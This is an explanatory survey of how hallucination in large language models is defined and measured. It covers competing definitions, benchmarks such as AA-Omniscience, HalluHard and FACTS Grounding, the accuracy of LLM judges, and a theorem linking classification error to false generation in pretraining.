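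It is harder to judge whether a statement is misleading than whether it is false. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, quotes a computer-written basketball report in which one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something untrue. He also objects to treating all hallucinations as equally serious. If a medical summary wrongly records that a patient was vomiting, the error could affect treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife probably wouldn't.

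*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) uses a still broader definition that includes faulty logic, such as concluding from a = b and b = c that a ≠ c. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) uses a narrower one. It includes only false memorization, where a model contradicts its training data, and false generalization, where it wrongly extends what it learned to a new case. Errors caused by outdated knowledge are excluded, so if a model trained before the repairs answers that the bridge is open, that isn't a hallucination. A driver who relies on the answer still ends up at a closed bridge, and someone without access to the training data may have no way to tell which kind of error it was.

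### Falsehoods stated with confidence

The narrowest common definition, used by Kalai and colleagues, counts only confident, plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, so it excludes hedged answers. They treat hallucinations as one kind of error. In their framework, every plausible piece of text is either valid or an error, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error but not a hallucination. Their theorem about pretraining applies to errors of any kind, so it doesn't depend on how hallucination is defined.

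They also mention a common alternative definition of hallucination as output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their result holds under this definition too, because they assume the training data contains no falsehoods. The two definitions differ on real data. If a model repeats a popular myth from the web, its output is false but grounded in its training data.

The four responses fare as follows:

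| Definition of hallucination | "The steel bridge" | "1935" | "I am not sure, but I think 1935" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not supported by the source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| False about the world | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Confident falsehood | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anything but the one correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last definition comes from an earlier mathematical argument that hallucination is inevitable. Xu criticizes it partly because it counts "I don't know" as an error. The word "usually" is needed because a checker has to decide whether "I think 1935" asserts that the bridge opened in 1935 or only reports a guess.

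Excluding hedged answers makes sense because a hedge warns the reader to check. But a model that put "I am not sure" in front of every answer would never hallucinate by this definition, and its warnings would be useless.

### An audit of 91 papers

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the definitions used in 91 papers about text models, all with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Hallucination was defined as a confident or plausible error in 32 papers (35%), any factual error in 36, unfaithfulness to a source or context in 19, and inconsistency within a response in four. The share that excludes hedged answers may be lower than 35%, since nearly everything a modern language model writes is plausible. In 55 of the papers, the researchers treated all incorrect outputs alike.

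Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on papers about hallucination. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has) as one of the most important ways to categorize hallucinations. The sample is small, but the respondents answered before they saw the categories Kim and colleagues proposed.

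### Confabulations and semantic illusions

To derive those categories, Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several different instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks words. None of these versions added hints.

If any attempt produced the right answer, they labelled the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If every attempt failed and the model never expressed doubt, they labelled the error a confabulation, on the theory that the model lacked the knowledge or couldn't retrieve it. If every attempt failed but the model expressed doubt at least once, they labelled the error expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.

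They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of errors that counted as hallucinations therefore dropped from 98% to 68%.

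This happens because each label applies to a question, not to an individual answer. If a model answers "1935" without hedging but says "I don't know" to a paraphrase, and never gets the date right, the label is expressed uncertainty. If it first says "I don't know" and then answers "1932" to a paraphrase, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. Neither result fits well with Kim and colleagues' recommended definition of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response.

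The test may also count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guessed someone's birth month at random 30 times would have a 93% chance of being right at least once. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of Gemma's attempts and 13% of Llama's were right. Kim and colleagues also note that adding paraphrases can only lower the measured rate of confabulations, by turning up right answers, so that rate is an upper limit on how often knowledge is inaccessible. The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases, though.

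### What 14 methods detect and correct

Kim and colleagues then used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. The table below shows the average results for the seven methods that rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty. The first figure in each cell is for labels from answer-only instructions, and the second is for labels that include the invitation to say "I don't know".

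| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Share of errors missed | 34% / 50% | 36% / 36% | 23% / 31% |
| Share of detected errors corrected | 4% / 2% | 30% / 30% | 0% / 0.4% |

These methods fixed nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected and almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better, correcting about 20% of confabulations, but they too corrected more semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap in correction rates doesn't follow from defining a confabulation as an error that rewording can't fix, because it also appears for methods that don't reword anything. The gap could still partly reflect difficulty, since questions that a model never gets right are probably harder in general.

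The detection results are less clear. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which they don't consider hallucination, so a method can look good without catching many confident falsehoods. But the share of errors missed varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. And an error labelled as expressed uncertainty may have begun as a confident falsehood, in which case a detector was right to flag it.

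Methods that look for doubt in the model's words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such words. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal state detected confabulations best, and those that compare the meanings of several answers corrected the most semantic illusions.

### Stating the reference

Kim and colleagues want researchers to adopt one strict definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would instead let the definition vary by task, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They ask researchers to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it is available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence if two disagree). They count an output as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim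 *c* for which T(*x*, *c*) = false, where *x* is the input and T is a function that uses the reference world and the conflict policy to label claims true, false or unknown.

In one example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Whether the reply is an error depends on whether the reference is the passage or the real world. The same is true of a summary that corrects its source.

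Liu and colleagues present their definition as a unification of earlier ones, but it handles unsupported additions awkwardly. If a model says a bridge is steel and the source article doesn't mention the material, the claim is unknown, and the definition counts only false claims as hallucinations. To match the definition that Maynez and colleagues use, a researcher would have to add a rule that anything missing from the article is false. Liu and colleagues also say that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true", and their definition doesn't cover such hedged claims unless the model gives something testable, such as a 70% probability.

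They disagree with Kalai and colleagues about how much abstention solves. A model that wrongly believes a web page has no "Submit" button might say that it is unsure how to proceed. Abstaining prevents the hallucination because the model makes no false statement, but the model is still wrong about the page and still fails at the task.

### Van Deemter's restaurants

Existing definitions of hallucination can disagree even when the source is simple and fixed. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) imagines a program that has to put three facts into words: a place is a restaurant, it serves Italian food and its prices are low. One scheme uses "hallucination" for output that doesn't follow from the input and "omission" for input that doesn't follow from the output. Under this scheme, "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" both count as hallucination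 plus omission, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the input. Ji and colleagues' scheme separates those two, but it groups "a veggie restaurant" with "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although only the first leaves out any of the facts.

Van Deemter combines the two schemes by checking whether each side follows from the other and, if neither does, whether they contradict each other:

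| Output | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak |
| An affordable veggie Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong |
| A veggie restaurant | No | No | Independent |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradictory |

This approach is tidier, but van Deemter acknowledges its limits. Logic can't settle whether "a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C, or how to classify an addition that is very likely but not certain. "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as "a veggie restaurant". The full scheme works only if the task is to express everything in the input, so summaries, which are supposed to leave things out, need a modified version. An essay or an answer to an open question has no input of this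 kind to check against, so a checker must judge whether the text is true. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always do this objectively for a political essay.

### "Confabulation" and "fabrication"

Some researchers want to drop the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model perceives things. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes one philosophical objection, that a model is indifferent to truth and so can't be misperceiving it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". In everyday English, though, that word often implies intent. Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" for only one type, while Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too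 established to replace.

### Disputed labels in classification

People can disagree about whether a statement is a hallucination. Reiter describes readers who disagreed about a sentence crediting a basketball team's "frontcourt", because some thought the word meant two players and others three. Classifiers have a similar problem, because people can disagree about the right label. For example, two radiologists may read the same scan differently.

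A classifier's answer key defines what counts as an error before the test begins. Liu and colleagues treat a fixed key as a special case of their definition of hallucination, in which you check an output just by looking it up in a set of right answers. If the correct label for one scan in 100 is disputed, the model's accuracy can change by at most one percentage point.

Changing the definition of hallucination can change the verdict on most of the outputs at once. If the BBC journalists' sentences were all true, as Maynez and colleagues presumed, their hallucination rate is 77% when unsupported statements count and zero when only false ones do. The contrast with classification is weaker when the labels are vague, because people may disagree about whether a comment is offensive as often as about whether a summary is misleading.

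## How hallucination rates are calculated

Two systems take the same test of 100 factual questions. System A gets 60 right and 36 wrong, and abstains on four. System B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. A tester could score these results in at least five ways:

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Share wrong | wrong / all questions | 36% | 10% |
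| Error rate on attempts | wrong / (right + wrong) | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | wrong / (wrong + abstentions) | 90% | 20% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 24 | 40 |

System A is more accurate, but System B does better on every other measure. Any of the three percentages based on wrong answers could be called the "hallucination rate", so System A's rate could be 36%, 37.5% or 90%.

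The share wrong is the chance that a question from the test gets a false answer. The error rate on attempts is the chance that an answer the system gives is false, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe that answer. The wrong share of non-correct responses leaves out the questions the system got right and measures how often it gave a false answer to the rest instead of abstaining.

This third percentage can get worse when a system improves. If System A learned the answers to the four questions it had declined, it would get 64 right and still get 36 wrong. Its accuracy would go up, but the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong would rise from 90% to 100%. A system with 99 right answers and 1 wrong answer would also score 100%.

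In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If each wrong answer instead subtracted *k* points, System A would score 60 − 36*k* and System B 50 − 10*k*. System A would score higher if *k* were below about 0.38, and System B if it were above. System A would therefore suit someone for whom a wrong answer does little harm, such as a player in a pub quiz with no penalties, and System B would suit someone looking up drug doses.

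### Short questions: AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that reports accuracy, a net score and the share of non-correct responses that are wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues wrote the paper at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

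The developers used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources. Each question needed one short, exact answer. The software revised or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test difficult.

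A model takes the test without web search or other tools, under instructions that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then compares each response with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the key lists 24.8. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

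If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hedged answers can avoid the penalty. In one example from the grading instructions, a model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the grade is "not attempted". The grade would presumably be the same if both names were wrong.

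Of the 36 models in the 2025 study, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had a net score above zero. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table below come from the paper and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test. The last three columns are calculated from those rates, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's net score, which the paper gives directly. The calculated values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

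| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share wrong | Net score | Wrong share of answers graded right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model because it often abstained, but it answered few questions correctly. Of the answers the grader marked right or wrong, about 58% were wrong, much the same as for GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Haiku with a search engine, where frequent abstention is useful because the model can pass on the questions it doesn't answer. The low hallucination rate is less reassuring to someone who already has an answer from Haiku and can't check it.

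A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of zero and would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each wrong answer. All four models in the table would then beat a model that always abstained. Claude 4.1 Opus would score about 20 and Haiku about 5. Systems A and B would score 42 and 45.

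The paper also notes that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour OpenAI's models, if the wording happens to suit them.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026, with 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower because of these changes, so the results can't be compared with those from 2025.

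These were the leaders at the start of November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (another reasoning setting), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

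A different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. For every 100 questions, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable would have the higher net score if each wrong answer subtracted less than about half a point.

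Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but wasn't in the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

The Claude entries include a fallback model, a second model that answers some of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that the fallback model answered 9% of the questions for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5. The scores therefore describe the product that customers use rather than a single model.

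A new model can have a better net score but a worse hallucination rate than the one it replaces. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain. Because the net score rose, its extra right answers must have outnumbered its extra wrong ones.

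Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall index of model ability. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. The test would add 6.5 points to System A's index score and 9 to System B's.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Longer answers are harder to grade because they can be partly right. Suppose a model reads the newspaper article about the bridge and writes, "The steel bridge, which opened in 1935, will close for repairs." The article supports the claim about repairs, contradicts the date and doesn't mention steel. The hallucination rate for this sentence is 33% if only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, or 67% if claims missing from the article count too.

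FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made counting individual claims a standard method. It breaks a long text into "atomic" facts, each short enough to check separately, and measures the share that a source supports. In SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, a language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The model then runs five Google searches for each claim, reading the results of one before writing the next query, and decides whether the results support the claim.

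SAFE reads only the snippets in search results. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for facts found in an encyclopedia but not for details in a table or footnote. SAFE may reject a true claim because the supporting passage isn't in the snippet, or accept a false one because the snippet is ambiguous.

Counting claims gives much lower rates than counting responses. If 5% of a model's claims are false and each response contains 20 claims, about 64% of its responses will contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors occur independently. If errors cluster in a few bad responses, the share of responses with a false claim will be lower.

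A rate per claim also doesn't reflect how much the model writes. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions and found that 46.2% of claims were hallucinated at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. But the model made more claims at high effort, so the number the judge could sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, and the number of hallucinations in the sample rose from about 547 to about 651.

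### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be a harder test with a more thorough judge. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

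For law, research and medicine, the judging has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation, leaving out hedges and any citation that isn't attached to a particular claim.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited source and for evidence about the claim. It can search up to five times, and it opens full web pages and PDFs.
3. A program selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
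4. The judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the judge extracted and could verify. In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

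Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole response. It flags the response if it finds even one invented package, faulty installation command or nonexistent function.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and sampled up to five claims from each response. They used all 200 programming questions. These are some of the resulting hallucination rates:

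| Model | Average | Programming | Medical | Research | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

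These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Fan and colleagues found that larger and more recent models in the same family generally hallucinated less.

The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the source supports only part of it or if the citation has a wrong detail. In one case, it rejected a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination. False statements without citations aren't counted, so the figure of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about research was false. The average column combines rates per claim for three of the fields with a rate per response for programming.

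A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on how many rounds of conversation the test includes. In the three fields with citations, rates rose in later rounds, partly because models repeated their own incorrect references. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first round of the research conversations reappeared later. In programming, rates fell in later rounds, apparently because the questions became narrower.

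On research questions, web search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 73.8% to 51.6%. The judge's instructions for legal questions, which Fan and colleagues say resemble those for research, count any claim with a bad reference as unsupported. If the same rule applied to research questions, the difference between the two shares is the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. On that assumption, web search reduced this share only from about 46% to 45% for GPT-5.2, but from about 45% to 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT more often cited research papers, which the models couldn't open as PDFs, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic sources.

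### Summaries and supplied documents

Checking is simpler if the model works from a document that the tester supplies, because the judge doesn't have to search for evidence. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that works this way. Language models summarize a set of documents, another model compares each summary with its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain unsupported material. Vectara switched to a more varied set of documents and updated its method after the best models' scores became too close to tell the models apart. Rates from before these changes therefore can't be compared with later ones.

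Just as a model can avoid wrong answers by abstaining, it can avoid unsupported material by copying the first sentence of every document, though its summaries would be close to useless. A longer summary also has more chances to include an unsupported detail than a shorter one, and a single such detail is enough to fail it.

FACTS Grounding, one of a set of tests from Google, has models answer requests using a long document and reports the share of responses that pass. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which were leading models in late 2025. The test also fails responses that stay faithful to the document but don't deal properly with the request, so GPT-5 did not necessarily hallucinate in the other 30.4% of its responses.

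The same set of tests includes factual questions that models answer from memory. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini score almost the same when they work from a document, but about 21 points apart when they answer from memory. Staying faithful to a document and remembering facts are evidently different abilities, so a hallucination rate for one is a poor guide to the other.

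### The judge is a classifier

Checking this much text by hand takes too long. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check ten of HalluHard's research answers. Testers use a language model as the judge instead. Like any hallucination detector, the judge is a classifier. It has a sensitivity (the share of hallucinations it flags) and a specificity (the share of sound claims it passes).

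Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 2,000 claims, of which 100 (5%) are hallucinations. It flags 90 of the hallucinations and 95 of the 1,900 sound claims, for a total of 185 and a measured rate of 9.25%. The judge classifies nearly 95% of the claims correctly, but the measured rate is almost twice the true one and more than half of the flagged claims are sound.

The general formula is:

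measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the model improved until only 1% of its claims were hallucinations, the rate measured with this judge would be 5.85%, so a fivefold improvement would look like a drop of about a third. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 5%. When hallucinations are common, the measured rate is too low, and a true rate of 80% would be measured as 73%.

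Such errors could also make good models hard to tell apart on a leaderboard like Vectara's. With the same judge, models with true rates of 1% and 2% would have measured rates of 5.85% and 6.7%.

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new outputs as on the outputs people used to check it. A judge that makes more errors on long or technical claims would need a separate correction for each kind of claim.

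Published studies tend to give overall agreement with people, which isn't enough for the correction. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues had the two students label more than 120 claims and then compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on:

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
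| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question of whether a source supports a claim. But it beat the OpenAI model by only about four claims, so a different set of ten answers could have reversed their order. Its lead over SAFE is easier to explain, because in half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source's text.

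On legal questions, a human reviewer agreed with HalluHard's judge on 94% of 100 references and 86% of decisions about content. The reviewer was checking the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement.

Many of the disagreements were about how closely a source had to match a claim. One student required the claim's own terms, while the other accepted a clear statement of the same idea. The automatic judges differed in the same way. One claim said a psychologist's book advises asking students guiding questions, and gave sample questions for a physics class. The book contains the general idea but not the samples. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim, and the OpenAI model accepted it.

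With 87.9% agreement, the measured rate could be off by up to about 12 percentage points if all the judge's mistakes go in one direction. An error that size wouldn't change the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble with research citations when it couldn't search, but it could easily change the order of two models a few points apart if the judge treats their writing styles differently.

Judging is easier in AA-Omniscience because each short answer has a key. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than the alternatives, but they don't give a figure for the agreement. Their grading instructions are also inconsistent. They require numbers to match the key to its last significant figure, but include an example in which "1.75" counts as correct for a height of 1.73 metres.

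In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests, including AA-Omniscience, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. This is some evidence that the choice of grader matters little, but AA-Omniscience is only one part of the index, so its scores may have changed more.

The answer key can also be wrong. SimpleQA's developers estimate that about 3% of the benchmark contains errors. GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on it, so these errors may account for much of the remaining 4.9%.

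### Four results for GPT-5

GPT-5 has very different results on four tests that all claim to measure something about hallucination:

| Test | Conditions | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family, no web search | about 1% | False claims as a share of all claims |
| HalluHard | Thinking, no web search | 64.8% | An average of rates per claim and per response |
| AA-Omniscience (2025) | High reasoning, no web search | 81% | Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses |
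| FACTS Grounding | Document supplied | 69.6% | Responses that pass |

The fourth number measures success, so it can't be compared with the others. The other three differ partly because their denominators differ. AA-Omniscience's 81% corresponds to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions. No comparable conversion is possible for HalluHard because the number of claims varies by model.

Much of the rest comes from the difficulty of the questions. LongFact's prompts, whose answers SAFE was built to check, cover topics with plenty of information online. By contrast, AA-Omniscience excludes questions that models found easy, and half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between five and 30 citations. A rate on questions chosen for their difficulty doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, where many questions are easy.

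Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but not enough for a correct answer. If so, a test using invented titles would give lower hallucination rates than one using obscure real titles.

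Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard, but it doesn't always lower the rate. With web search, the same model's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by comparing models only within one test, but two models may rank differently on another test. The University of Hong Kong scored models separately on avoiding false statements and on staying faithful to what they were given. Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on factual accuracy (73 to 49) but lower on faithfulness (92 to 100), so which of the two hallucinates less depends on the measure used.

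## The mathematical link between classification error and false generation

If a language model can't distinguish a true birthday from a false one, pretraining will lead it to generate false ones. Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which they released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Roughly, a base model's rate of false generation is at least twice its error rate on a yes-or-no task made from the same material. The theorem assumes that the training data has no false statements, so it describes a source of error that cleaning the data wouldn't remove.

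### The Is-It-Valid problem

For each question *c*, Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible responses into a valid set, V_c, and an error set, E_c. If the question asks for a birthday in a fixed format, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the 364 wrong dates. A longer response counts as an error if any part of it is false.

The training data follows a distribution *p*, which assigns zero probability to false responses. The trained model has its own distribution, *p̂*. The generation error, err, is the probability that a response sampled from *p̂* is false.

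In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels question-and-response pairs as "valid" or "error". Half of the pairs are valid ones drawn from *p*. Each of the others combines a sampled question with one of its erroneous responses, picked at random. The classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is the share of pairs it labels wrongly.

Any language model can classify responses as "valid" or "error" without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every response. The label is "valid" if that probability is above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any question, and "error" otherwise. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364. A model that gives the correct date a probability near 1 labels only that date "valid". A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates gives each one 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so it labels every date "error",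 including the correct one.

### The bound

The theorem holds for any model p̂:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any question. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of all responses above the threshold. It is the gap between T's probability under the model and its probability under the training distribution.

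Suppose a model mislabels 10% of the Is-It-Valid examples for birthdays and δ is 0.02. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02 = 0.1745, so at least 17.45% of its responses must be false.

A model could have an err_iiv of 10% if it has memorized the birthdays that 80% of questions ask about and picks a random date for the other 20%. As a classifier, it correctly rejects every wrong date and accepts the right dates it has memorized. It also rejects the right dates it hasn't memorized, which make up 20% of the valid half and so 10% of all examples. Here δ is zero, and the bound requires a generation error of at least 19.5%. The actual generation error is 19.9%, because a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

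The factor of two can't be much larger, because a classifier that does no better than a coin toss has an err_iiv of 0.5 and no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The bound is useless for true-or-false questions because E_c has only one member, which makes the second term at least 1. Kalai and colleagues give a separate theorem for questions with few options.

### The proof

A classifier can err by accepting a wrong response or by rejecting a right one. The proof connects each kind of error to false generation. Let K = min|E_c| and k = max|V_c|. For birthdays, K = 364 and k = 2.

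If the classifier accepts a wrong date, the model must have given that date a probability above the threshold of 1/K. If the question comes up with frequency μ, the date adds more than μ/K to the generation error, err. It adds at most μ/(2K) to err_iiv, because errors make up half of the Is-It-Valid examples and the question's share of that half is divided equally among at least K errors. Every wrong response above the threshold therefore counts at least twice as much in err as in err_iiv.

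Now suppose the classifier rejects valid responses that make up a share *b* of the training distribution. They add *b*/2 to err_iiv, since valid pairs are half of the examples. All the training data is valid, so *b* is also the total share of the training distribution below the threshold. The model's total probability below the threshold differs from *b* by at most δ. The valid responses below the threshold have a total probability of at most k/K, because each question has at most k of them and each has a probability of at most 1/K. Errors below the threshold therefore have a total probability of at least *b* − δ − k/K, which is twice the contribution to err_iiv minus δ and k/K. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

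In the birthday example, *b* is 20%. The model has to put 20% of its probability on responses below the threshold, and at most 0.55% can go to valid ones.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

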